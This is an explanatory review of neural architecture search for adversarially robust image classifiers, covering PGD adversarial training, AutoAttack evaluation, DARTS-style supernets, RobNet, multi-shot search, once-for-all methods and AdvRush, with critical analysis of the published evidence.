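# Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness

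## Background: adversarial training and architecture search

Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to design neural networks. A person chooses the allowed building blocks, and a program decides which blocks the network uses and how they connect. Researchers first used such programs to find networks that classify ordinary images accurately. Since about 2019, a smaller group has used them to find networks that resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network err.

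Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, adjusts a network's weights but not its architecture. Robust architecture search is based on the hypothesis that architecture also matters, so two networks of similar size, trained in the same way against the same attack, may differ in robustness. Most of the evidence on whether a search can find the more robust network comes from small image datasets, most commonly CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

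### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. A perturbation $\delta$, which is a list of changes to the pixel values, turns $x$ into an adversarial example if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and $\delta$ belongs to an allowed set $S$. The set is needed because an unrestricted perturbation could replace the image with a different one. $S$ is usually defined by an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

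An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A bound of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to 8 in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Each change in shade is faint, but the attacker can choose its direction separately for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

Adversarial training fits the network to perturbed images in place of clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as

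$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution (in practice, over the training set). The loss $L$, usually cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which the loss stays low even under the worst perturbation.

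Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set $S$, the lowest achievable loss depends on the architecture, although the formula does not include it. They studied this by varying network size. Small networks that learned well from clean images could collapse under adversarial training and predict one class for every input, while larger ones reached a lower adversarial loss. Robust architecture search extends this work from network size to wiring.

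### One training step with PGD-7

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD-$k$ takes $k$ gradient steps within the perturbation bound. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2/255 at a bound of 8/255, and many robust searches have kept those settings.

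1. Draw a batch of images, and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Run the images through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the allowed window back to the window's edge. This is the projection, written $\Pi$ below.
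5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves.
6. Update the weights once, by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed batch.

Steps 2 to 4 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big), \qquad \alpha = 2/255$$

If the random start moves the red value from 120 to 117 and the gradient is positive every time, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, outside the window, so the projection returns it to 128, and the seventh leaves it there. Training then updates the weights and discards the perturbed image. The next time the same photograph is used, the attack starts again against the new weights. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of PGD steps, as *Adversarial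 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

Step 6 raises a theoretical concern because the gradient at one particular perturbation may not be a gradient of the whole min-max objective. By Danskin's theorem, it is if the perturbation is a true maximiser and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues observe that the adversarial loss still drops steadily during training.

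### Why robust accuracy needs a named attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. According to Croce and colleagues, computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks under bounds of this kind. Researchers therefore estimate it by running an attack and measuring the share of images the network still classifies correctly. A better attack may cause more errors, so this estimate is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

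The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained varied with the attack, even though its weights stayed the same. It was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM (an attack that takes a single gradient step), 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that when PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the attack's strength. They also found that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so it can make the network look more robust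 than it is.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. AutoAttack runs them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 published models, robust accuracy fell below the published figure in nearly every case, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. AutoAttack gives a tighter upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, which may be lower still.

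This matters a great deal for architecture search because the differences between architectures are often smaller than the differences between attacks. In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) trained seven networks on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD-7 adversarial training, then attacked each in several ways at a bound of 0.031 (about 8/255). Two of the networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, were designed by hand. DARTS and P-DARTS came from searches for clean accuracy alone, and RobNet-free, RACL and AdvRush came from searches for robustness.

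| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.09% | 45.86% | 45.53% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.95% | 50.49% | 49.92% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | 85.17% | 50.45% | 49.28% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | 85.37% | 51.32% | 50.91% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | 85.00% | 52.09% | 51.14% | 48.56% |
| RACL | 84.63% | 50.62% | 50.47% | 47.64% |
| AdvRush | 87.30% | 53.07% | 52.80% | 50.05% |

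The seven networks rank in the same order under every attack in the comparison, but comparing scores across different attacks can give the wrong order. DARTS scores 50.45% under PGD-20 and AdvRush scores 50.05% under AutoAttack, yet AdvRush leads DARTS by more than two and a half points when both are tested with the same attack. The size of a lead also depends on the attack. RobNet-free is 0.77 points ahead of P-DARTS under PGD-20 but only 0.04 points ahead under AutoAttack. The comparison includes no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so a lead of 0.04 points should count as a tie.

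Figures from different papers are hard to combine even when the attack matches. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that DenseNet-121 trained with PGD-7 scores 47.93% under PGD-20 at the same bound, about two and a half points below the figure in the table. The architecture is the same, so the gap presumably comes from other training details.

### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

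Architecture search has three parts, and the survey *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) uses them to sort methods. The search space is the set of architectures the search may return. The search strategy is the rule for moving through that set, such as gradient descent, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines good candidates. The performance estimate is a way of judging a candidate without training it in full.

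Early searches took so much computation because they had to estimate how well each candidate architecture performed. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites a reinforcement-learning search that used 2,000 GPU-days and an evolutionary search that used 3,150, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. The paper's own method, differentiable architecture search, took four GPU-days. Most searches for robust architectures use the DARTS search space, and many also use its search strategy.

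### Cells

The DARTS search space describes a cell rather than a whole network. A cell is a small graph of operations that the network repeats many times. Each node holds a feature map, the grid of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and each edge applies an operation to a feature map.

A cell has two input nodes, which carry the outputs of the two preceding cells, and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node can receive edges from both input nodes and from every earlier intermediate node, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible edges. Each intermediate node sums the feature maps it receives, and the cell concatenates the four resulting maps to form its output.

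Each edge has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions, which slide a small learned filter over the feature map. Two of these are separable convolutions, of sizes 3×3 and 5×5, which split the filtering into two stages to reduce computation. The other two are dilated convolutions of the same sizes, whose filters have gaps and so cover a wider area. There are also two 3×3 pooling operations, one taking the maximum of each neighbourhood and the other the average. The skip operation passes the feature map on unchanged, and the zero operation passes on nothing, which effectively removes the edge.

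The network is a stack of cells, each of which takes the outputs of the previous two cells as input. Most are normal cells, which preserve the width and height of the feature map. The cells at one third and two thirds of the depth are reduction cells, which halve both. All normal cells share one design and all reduction cells share another, so the search only has to choose two graphs. Each intermediate node in a finished cell keeps two incoming edges. With this restriction, Liu and colleagues count about $10^9$ possible cells of each kind, and therefore about $10^{18}$ pairs.

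### The supernet and the DARTS relaxation

Training $10^{18}$ networks is infeasible, so the usual approach is to train a single large network, the supernet, which contains every candidate as a sub-network. A cell-based supernet includes all fourteen edges, and each edge holds all its candidate operations. A candidate is defined by which operations are left on, and it takes its weights from the supernet. This is called weight sharing, because two candidates with the same 3×3 convolution on the same edge use the same filter. Some papers, among them *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), call the supernet a one-shot model.

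A search can switch operations on and off at random and compare the results, as Guo and colleagues do. DARTS instead keeps everything on and turns the choice into a matter of degree. On each edge, with the eight candidate operations numbered $o_1$ to $o_8$, it replaces the single operation by a mixture of all eight. Their shares $p_1$ to $p_8$ depend on eight numbers, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_8$, that belong to that edge:

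$$\text{mixture}(x) = p_1\, o_1(x) + \dots + p_8\, o_8(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ are the architecture parameters (not the step size of PGD). The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. All the $\alpha$ start at zero, so each of the eight operations starts with a share of one eighth. Because the output varies smoothly with $\alpha$, gradient descent can adjust the architecture much as it adjusts weights.

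It does so in two levels. Write $w$ for the supernet's weights, and let $L_{train}$ and $L_{val}$ be the losses on two separate halves of the training data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

In words, find the architecture that does best on held-out images once its weights have fitted the training images. Solving the lower level properly would mean training the supernet to the end after every small change in $\alpha$, so DARTS alternates between two cheap updates:

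- With $w$ fixed, move $\alpha$ one step down the gradient of $L_{val}(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha)$. The expression in place of $w^*$ is a guess at the trained weights, made by looking a single training step of size $\xi$ ahead.
- With $\alpha$ fixed, move $w$ one step down the gradient of $L_{train}$.

Setting $\xi$ to zero saves time, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues it raised the resulting network's test error from 2.76% to 3.00%. Fitting $\alpha$ and $w$ in turn on all the data, instead of on separate halves, raised it more, to 4.16%. That was worse than the 3.29% they got by picking the best of 24 random architectures. They suspect that the architecture parameters had overfitted.

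The search ends by rounding the continuous architecture to a discrete one. Each intermediate node keeps its two strongest incoming operations, excluding zero operations, from two different earlier nodes. Suppose that the largest share on an edge is 0.20, for a separable convolution, and the next is 0.18, for a skip. If the edge survives, only the convolution remains, although it made up just a fifth of the mixture that the search evaluated. Liu and colleagues concede that the continuous and discrete architectures may differ in quality. They discard the search weights and train the final network from scratch, with 20 cells instead of the 8 used in the search.

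### What makes a robust search difficult

Researchers can check a candidate architecture's clean accuracy by training it, which is slow but feasible for a handful of finalists. To measure its robust accuracy after adversarial training, they must run that training, with its seven attack steps per weight update, and then attack the trained network. Putting the attack inside the DARTS scheme adds a third nested problem, since the search must find an architecture whose weights do well against perturbations that depend on those weights.

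So robust searches rely on estimates, especially those made with shared weights. They assume that if candidate P beats candidate Q with weights from the supernet, P will also beat Q when each has trained alone. Guo and colleagues take this nearly monotonic relation from Bender and colleagues and do not re-test it for robust accuracy. It may not hold there, because one set of weights has to serve every candidate and may suit some much better than others, and adversarial training demands more of a network's capacity than ordinary training does. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, three more epochs (passes over the training data) of adversarial training substantially raised the robust accuracy of sampled candidates, so the inherited weights had understated what those candidates could do. This could distort the ranking, since the understatement may be larger for some candidates than for others.

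### Robustness after which kind of training?

One architecture may be more robust than another after adversarial training, which is what matters to someone who wants a robust classifier, or after ordinary training on clean images, when the network's structure is its only defence. A search that targets ordinary training takes far less computation because it never has to train the supernet on adversarial examples. In AdvRush, Mok and colleagues give the supernet ordinary training and steer the search towards architectures that they expect to be robust however the weights were trained, a property they call intrinsic robustness. But most of the results they report, including all those on other datasets, are for networks that then went through adversarial training.

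Architectures rank differently after ordinary training than after adversarial training, which suggests that intrinsic robustness is not a single property. Mok and colleagues also gave their seven networks ordinary training and attacked them with FGSM. AdvRush again came first, with 55.91% accuracy, followed by P-DARTS (54.51%), RACL (52.38%), ResNet-18 (50.71%), DARTS (50.56%) and DenseNet-121 (45.51%). RobNet-free, which was second under AutoAttack after adversarial training, came last with 36.99%. ResNet-18 rose from last place to fourth.

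Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the AutoAttack and FGSM rankings of these seven networks, it is about 0.24. Much of the disagreement is due to RobNet-free, and tau is 0.6 without it. Seven networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and FGSM is a weak test. The network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy ten points higher under FGSM than under PGD-20. Still, a search that targets robustness after ordinary training needs separate evidence that the architecture it selects is also robust after adversarial training.

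## Sampling networks from one adversarially trained supernet

Adversarially training a thousand candidate networks one at a time takes more computation than most researchers have. Guo and colleagues instead trained one supernet adversarially and sampled their candidates from it. They wanted to compare the robust accuracy of many architectures and find what the robust ones had in common. They used those patterns to select a few networks, which they named RobNets.

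### Three operations on 14 edges

RobNet uses the 14-edge cell of the DARTS search space but cuts the eight candidate operations to three: a 3×3 separable convolution, the skip operation and the zero operation. Having fewer operations makes adversarial training less demanding.

The rules for combining operations are looser than in DARTS. A RobNet edge can hold the convolution and the skip at the same time, and a node can keep all its incoming edges instead of just two. The architecture parameters become switches, each either 0 or 1, and an edge computes

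$$o(x) = \alpha_{conv}\,\mathrm{conv}(x) + \alpha_{skip}\,x$$

An edge with both switches on adds its input to the convolution's output, forming a residual connection as in ResNet, while an edge with both off passes on nothing. Four settings for each of 14 edges give $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, possible cells, which Guo and colleagues round to $10^8$. Some of these cells are wired like ResNet and others like DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

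### A new sub-network for every batch

Training the supernet repeats five steps.

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Switch off some of the 28 operations (two on each of 14 edges) at random, which leaves one sub-network.
3. Attack the images with PGD-7, using that sub-network's gradients.
4. Update the sub-network's weights once on the perturbed images.
5. Switch everything back on.

Step 2 prevents the operations from relying on each other. If the whole supernet always ran together, one convolution could learn to correct another's errors and then do badly in any candidate without the other. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) notes that sampling methods of this kind also need much less memory than training all the supernet's weights at once.

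Step 3 makes the search robust by attacking the current sub-network, which exposes the weaknesses of the weights about to be updated. An attack on the full supernet would expose the weaknesses of a network that differs from nearly every candidate. Because the sub-network changes with each batch, the adversarial examples never become specific to one architecture.

A faster attack in step 3 can ruin the search. In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained one supernet with PGD-7 and another with the single-step FGSM. They then ranked the same 200 random architectures in both, testing each supernet with the attack used to train it. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation (a rank measure similar to Kendall's tau) of 0.085. FGSM did work as a faster test on the supernet trained with PGD-7, where the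 FGSM and PGD-7 rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

### Why the candidates needed fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 random cells from the trained supernet, fine-tuned each one with three epochs of adversarial training, and then measured its accuracy under PGD. Fine-tuning adapts the weights, which all candidates had shared, to the individual cell. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, with a tail of weaker cells reaching down to about 42%.

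Ning and colleagues describe another problem with inherited weights. At test time, batch normalisation rescales each channel of a feature map using a mean and a variance accumulated during training. In a supernet, these statistics mix the outputs of many different sub-networks and are wrong for each of them. Without correction, the scores of sampled candidates were meaningless. Re-estimating the statistics on ten batches of images was enough to make the scores usable, so Ning and colleagues skipped fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also updates these statistics, which may explain part of the improvement that Guo and colleagues saw.

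For the search to work, the order of the candidates after three epochs has to match their order after full training. The scores themselves can be wrong, and probably are. The average random candidate scored 50.3% during the search, while RobNet-large, which Guo and colleagues had selected for robustness, scored 49.44% under PGD-20 after full training. (The attack and the test images may have differed.)

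There is reason to doubt that the candidates would rank in the same order if trained from scratch. Even a million training batches would cover at most one cell in 268, so the search evaluates nearly every candidate using a combination of weights that were never trained together. Ning and colleagues also report that the same short fine-tuning did not bring their architectures to the same level of accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not check the order directly by training a few dozen candidates from scratch and comparing the two rankings.

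### Picking RobNet-small, -medium and -large

Results from the 1,000 candidates suggested that denser cells are more robust and that convolutions help most on direct edges, which join each node to the next one in order. Guo and colleagues therefore kept only cells with an architecture density of at least 0.5 and a proportion of direct convolutions above 0.5.

The portion in the second rule presumably means the share of direct edges that carry a convolution. Elsewhere Guo and colleagues define it as direct convolutions divided by all the convolutions in the cell. But only four of the 14 edges are direct, so by that definition a cell with eight or more convolutions could never exceed one half.

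They defined three budgets by the number of convolutions in the cell: fewer than 7 for small, 8 to 10 for medium, and more than 11 for large. For each budget, they sampled 50 cells that passed the filters, fine-tuned them for three epochs and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. The resulting networks, RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large, have 4.41, 5.66 and 6.89 million parameters. RobNet-large-v2 uses the same cell as RobNet-large but has more channels and more cells, for a total of 33.42 million parameters.

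Guo and colleagues found the RobNets by random sampling with filters, and they call them representative architectures rather than the best ones. Because the filters excluded sparse cells, the density of the RobNets is not further evidence that density helps robustness.

### Letting every cell differ

So far, every cell in a network has had the same design. In the cell-free variant, each cell has its own design, so a network of $L$ cells has about $(10^8)^L$ possible architectures. Random sampling covers only a tiny fraction of these, and fine-tuning every sample takes a lot of compute, so Guo and colleagues looked for a quick measurement to reject bad candidates early.

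They took the idea from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output for an adversarial example differs from its output for the clean image. Guo and colleagues make a similar comparison inside the network, cell by cell, with the flow-of-solution-procedure (FSP) matrix. For cell $l$ it is

$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{h\,w}\sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w} F^{in}_{l,s,t}(x) \times F^{out}_{l,s,t}(x)$$

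where $F^{in}_{l,s,t}$ lists the values of all the input channels at position $(s,t)$, $F^{out}_{l,s,t}$ does the same for the output channels, and $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature map. The matrix has a row for each input channel and a column for each output channel. Each entry is the product of those two channels, averaged over all positions, so it records how strongly they are active in the same places. The FSP distance compares the matrices for $N$ clean images $x$ and their adversarial versions $x'$:

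$$L_l^{FSP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big\|G_l(x) - G_l(x')\big\|_2^2$$

If a cell has one input channel, one output channel and two positions, with inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 3 and 1, the single entry is (1×3 + 2×1)/2 = 2.5. If an attack raises the second output to 2 and changes nothing else, the entry becomes 3.5 and the squared distance is 1.

To choose RobNet-free, Guo and colleagues sampled 300 networks from the cell-free supernet and averaged the FSP distance over the last ten cells of each. They rejected every network whose average exceeded 0.006, which left 68. After fine-tuning those for three epochs, they chose the one with the highest robust accuracy. Filtering first meant they didn't have to fine-tune the other 232 networks, which would have taken 696 epochs of adversarial training.

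### How far to trust the FSP filter

The evidence for the filter comes from 50 sampled networks that were not fine-tuned. Guo and colleagues plotted each cell's FSP distance against the gap between the network's clean and robust accuracy, and found that the two rose together in the deeper cells. They conclude that a robust network has a low FSP distance in its deeper cells.

That conclusion goes beyond what the plots show, because a small gap between clean and robust accuracy doesn't imply high robust accuracy. A network with 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a gap of 30 points. One with 50% clean and 35% robust accuracy has a gap of 15 points but is worse on both measures. If FSP distance tracks the gap, the filter could keep the second network and reject the first.

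The sample is also small, and Guo and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. If it were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval with 50 networks would run from roughly 0.26 to 0.68, so the filter could be weak or fairly good. The networks also used inherited weights, which Guo and colleagues considered too poor for judging robustness directly.

Another weakness of FSP distance is that it depends on the scale of the feature maps. Doubling every value multiplies the matrix by four and the distance by sixteen, even if the network's decisions stay the same. Two architectures whose feature maps differ in scale could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold for reasons unrelated to robustness.

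The plots support FSP distance as a rough filter for discarding candidates whose clean and robust accuracy are far apart. To show that it finds robust networks, Guo and colleagues would also have had to fine-tune some of the 232 rejected candidates and check whether these did worse than the 68 that were kept.

It is also unclear which images were used to select the network. Guo and colleagues say they tested candidates on validation samples, but CIFAR-10 has only a training set and a test set, and they do not say how they made a validation set. This matters because the best-scoring of many candidates may owe part of its lead to chance. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 10,000 images is half a percentage point, so the best of 68 equally good networks could score as much as a point above their average by chance. If the validation samples were test images, some of that advantage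 could carry over into RobNet-free's published score, although the full training that followed would reduce it. Ning and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the 50,000 training images into 40,000 for training the supernets and 10,000 for judging candidates.

### Comparing candidates at the same size

Candidates in a supernet differ in size as well as wiring, and larger networks tend to be more robust. In the supernet that Ning and colleagues built with 44 initial channels, classifying one image took between 304 and 1,344 million floating-point operations (FLOPs), depending on the candidate. A search that picks the highest-scoring candidate will therefore favour large ones. But researchers usually widen the chosen network afterwards to fit a computing budget, and a smaller candidate might have done better once widened to the same budget.

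Their remedy, multi-shot search, uses eight supernets with the same search space and different widths, from 12 to 64 initial channels. Each gets 400 epochs of PGD-7 training. The search scores a candidate in all eight by the average of its clean and robust accuracy, then fits a curve to the scores:

$$r(C) = \frac{a}{1+(C/e^{b})^{c}}$$

$C$ is the candidate's size in FLOPs, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each candidate. The fitted curve gives an estimate of the candidate's score at the target size. Ning and colleagues chose this formula from seven by holding out one supernet at a time and predicting its scores from the others. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.921, excluding the smallest supernet, whose scores none of the formulas predicted well.

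The ranking of two architectures can reverse when the supernet's channel count changes. An architecture that won an ordinary search in the 24-channel supernet scored 0.594 there, while one chosen by multi-shot search scored 0.572. In the 64-channel supernet, the first scored 0.636 and the second 0.648, although the second needed fewer FLOPs (1,708 million against 2,140 million).

The effect on fully trained networks is smaller than the headline results suggest. Ning and colleagues report 53.6% accuracy under PGD-20 for their network at 2,000 million FLOPs, compared with 49.4% for RobNet-large. But the RobNet-large figures match those Guo and colleagues published, and the two groups trained their networks differently. ResNet-18 scored 45.60% in one paper and 51.9% in the other under the same attack. This 6.3-point difference for the same architecture is larger than the 4.2-point lead over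 RobNet-large.

A fairer comparison is with Ning and colleagues' ordinary one-supernet search, whose winners they widened to the same sizes and trained in the same way. Multi-shot search was ahead by 0.3 points under PGD-20 at 1,560 million FLOPs and by 0.6 points at 2,000 million. The standard deviations over four training runs were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the benefit is modest at best. Ning and colleagues also retrained RobNet-free on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it beat their network of similar size, 59.7% to 57.0%.

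The correlation of 0.921 shows that supernets of different widths evaluate the candidates similarly, but it leaves open whether those evaluations match the results of full adversarial training of each candidate alone.

### Once-for-all networks: REASON and ProARD

A once-for-all network is a supernet whose sub-networks differ mainly in size. *A Pairwise Comparison Relation-assisted Multi-objective Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search Method* (2024) describes them as varying in depth, width, convolution size and image resolution. Training starts with the largest network, followed by fine-tuning so that progressively smaller sub-networks also work. Gambella and colleagues list RobNet among the methods that start from a pre-trained network of this kind, but Guo and colleagues trained their own supernet for it.

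*Robustness Enhancement of Neural Networks via Architecture Search with Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called REASON. It samples random sub-networks with weights inherited from the supernet, measures the accuracy and robustness of each, and fits two fast predictors to the results. An evolutionary search then repeatedly uses the predictors to propose new candidates, which REASON measures in turn. The output is a Pareto set, the networks that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and robustness.

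REASON measures robustness with the CLEVER score instead of an attack. CLEVER samples gradients at points around an image to estimate how steeply the network's outputs can change there, and from that how much the image must change before the predicted class can change. This should keep the search from favouring networks that resist one particular attack, but it made little difference in practice. REASON found a network with 18.27% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet when it used CLEVER, and one with 18.05% when it used an attack-based measure.

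Those scores are low apparently because the networks had only ordinary training. ResNet-50 has 76.13% clean accuracy in the same comparison, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 60.20% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. REASON's network is more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD (18.27% to 8.67%) but less accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack (7.4% to 9.8%). In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues report 59.93% under PGD for REASON and 37.14% for RobNet-large. The RobNet-large figure matches the one Guo and colleagues published for adversarial training. REASON's score is more than three times its 18.27% in the first comparison, so the networks, weights or attack settings must have changed, and the 23-point lead is little evidence about the two architectures.

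*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) applies the once-for-all idea to adversarial training, to produce robust networks for many devices with different computing budgets without a new training run for each. Its dynamic network contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller networks, called students, which differ in depth, width and expansion (the number of channels in the middle of each block).

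ProARD first tried drawing students at random during training, as RobNet does, but this failed. The most accurate of 2,000 students from a ResNet-based network scored about 13 points below an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in both clean and robust accuracy. Weak inherited weights were acceptable in RobNet because it used them only to rank networks and then retrained the best ones, whereas ProARD deploys students with their inherited weights unchanged.

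They solved this by adversarially training the largest network for 300 epochs, then using it as the teacher for smaller networks. Three phases of 120 epochs followed, in which the students varied first in width, then in width and depth, and finally in expansion as well. In each phase, a student learned to match the teacher's output for a clean image when given either that image or a perturbed version of it. Compared with random sampling, this raised the best clean accuracy by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14 points for the ResNet-based network. For a version based on MobileNet, a family of small networks, the gains were 10 and 5 points.

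To choose a student for a given budget, Mousavi and colleagues measured the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and trained a small predictor on the results. Its typical error on 300 other students was under one percentage point. They then searched with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for several objectives. *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021) had already used NSGA-II on a supernet to trade off clean accuracy, robust accuracy and parameter count. ProARD's students need no further training, so the search scores the same weights that a device will run, and there is no retraining to change the ranking.

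On CIFAR-10, the chosen ResNet-based student reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD-20. A ResNet-50 that learned from a separate, larger teacher reached 86.0% and 52.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the student had higher clean accuracy (60.1% versus 55.3%) but slightly lower accuracy under PGD-20 (25.9% versus 26.5%). The evaluation used only FGSM and PGD-20, not the stricter AutoAttack.

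Mousavi and colleagues also say that ProARD cuts GPU time by a factor of 60 for 50 devices. The whole of ProARD would then have to use less GPU time than the baseline uses for a single device. Since the dynamic network trains for 660 epochs, that is plausible only if the baseline's GPU time per device includes much more than training one student, such as training a new teacher each time.

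## Gradient-based search with adversarial losses and smoothness penalties

RobNet and the other sampling methods choose candidates first and measure their robustness afterwards. A gradient-based search puts robustness into the loss, so that every update to the architecture parameters can take it into account. Most of these searches start from DARTS and modify its two-level objective:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + \gamma R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

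The penalty $R$ is large for fragile networks, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Without $R$, this is the ordinary DARTS objective.

Robustness can enter in three places. The search can train the supernet's weights on adversarial examples, which replaces $L_{train}$ with an adversarial loss. It can update the architecture parameters on adversarial examples, which does the same to $L_{val}$. Or it can keep both losses clean and let $R$ penalise some property that tends to go with fragility. (RACL instead constrains the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input.)

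An adversarial loss makes every update slower. If it is used only for the architecture and the weights are trained on clean images, it may also be a poor guide to which candidate would do well after adversarial training, because nearly every candidate fails the attack. The networks that Mok and colleagues tested, for example, had almost no accuracy under PGD after ordinary training. A smoothness penalty can still differ between two networks whose accuracy under attack is near zero.

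### AdvRush: penalising curvature

For fixed weights, the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is a function of its 3,072 pixel values. Mok and colleagues call the shape of this function the input loss landscape. An attack changes the pixel values slightly to reach a point where the loss is high. AdvRush favours architectures with a smooth landscape, in the hope that such small changes will raise the loss less.

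The Hessian $H$, a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient of the loss changes as the pixels change. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. AdvRush aims to make $\lambda_{max}$ small by penalising the Frobenius norm of $H$, which can never be smaller than $\lambda_{max}$:

$$\|H\|_F = \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

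Computing $H$ for every image would take far too long, but the search only needs to know what $H$ does to a direction $z$. A finite difference gives an approximation from two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

Averaging over many random directions would estimate the whole norm. To save time, AdvRush uses a single direction $z^*$, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one, which Mok and colleagues take from earlier work as a direction of high curvature. The penalty is then

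$$L_\lambda = \big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz^*) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|, \qquad z^* = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}$$

and $\gamma$ absorbs the division by $h$. Suppose an image had only one pixel value, with a gradient of 2 at the original image and 5 at the shifted one. The penalty would be 3. If the gradient were 5 at both points, the penalty would be 0, even though the loss would rise faster. AdvRush penalises bends in the loss and ignores steady slopes.

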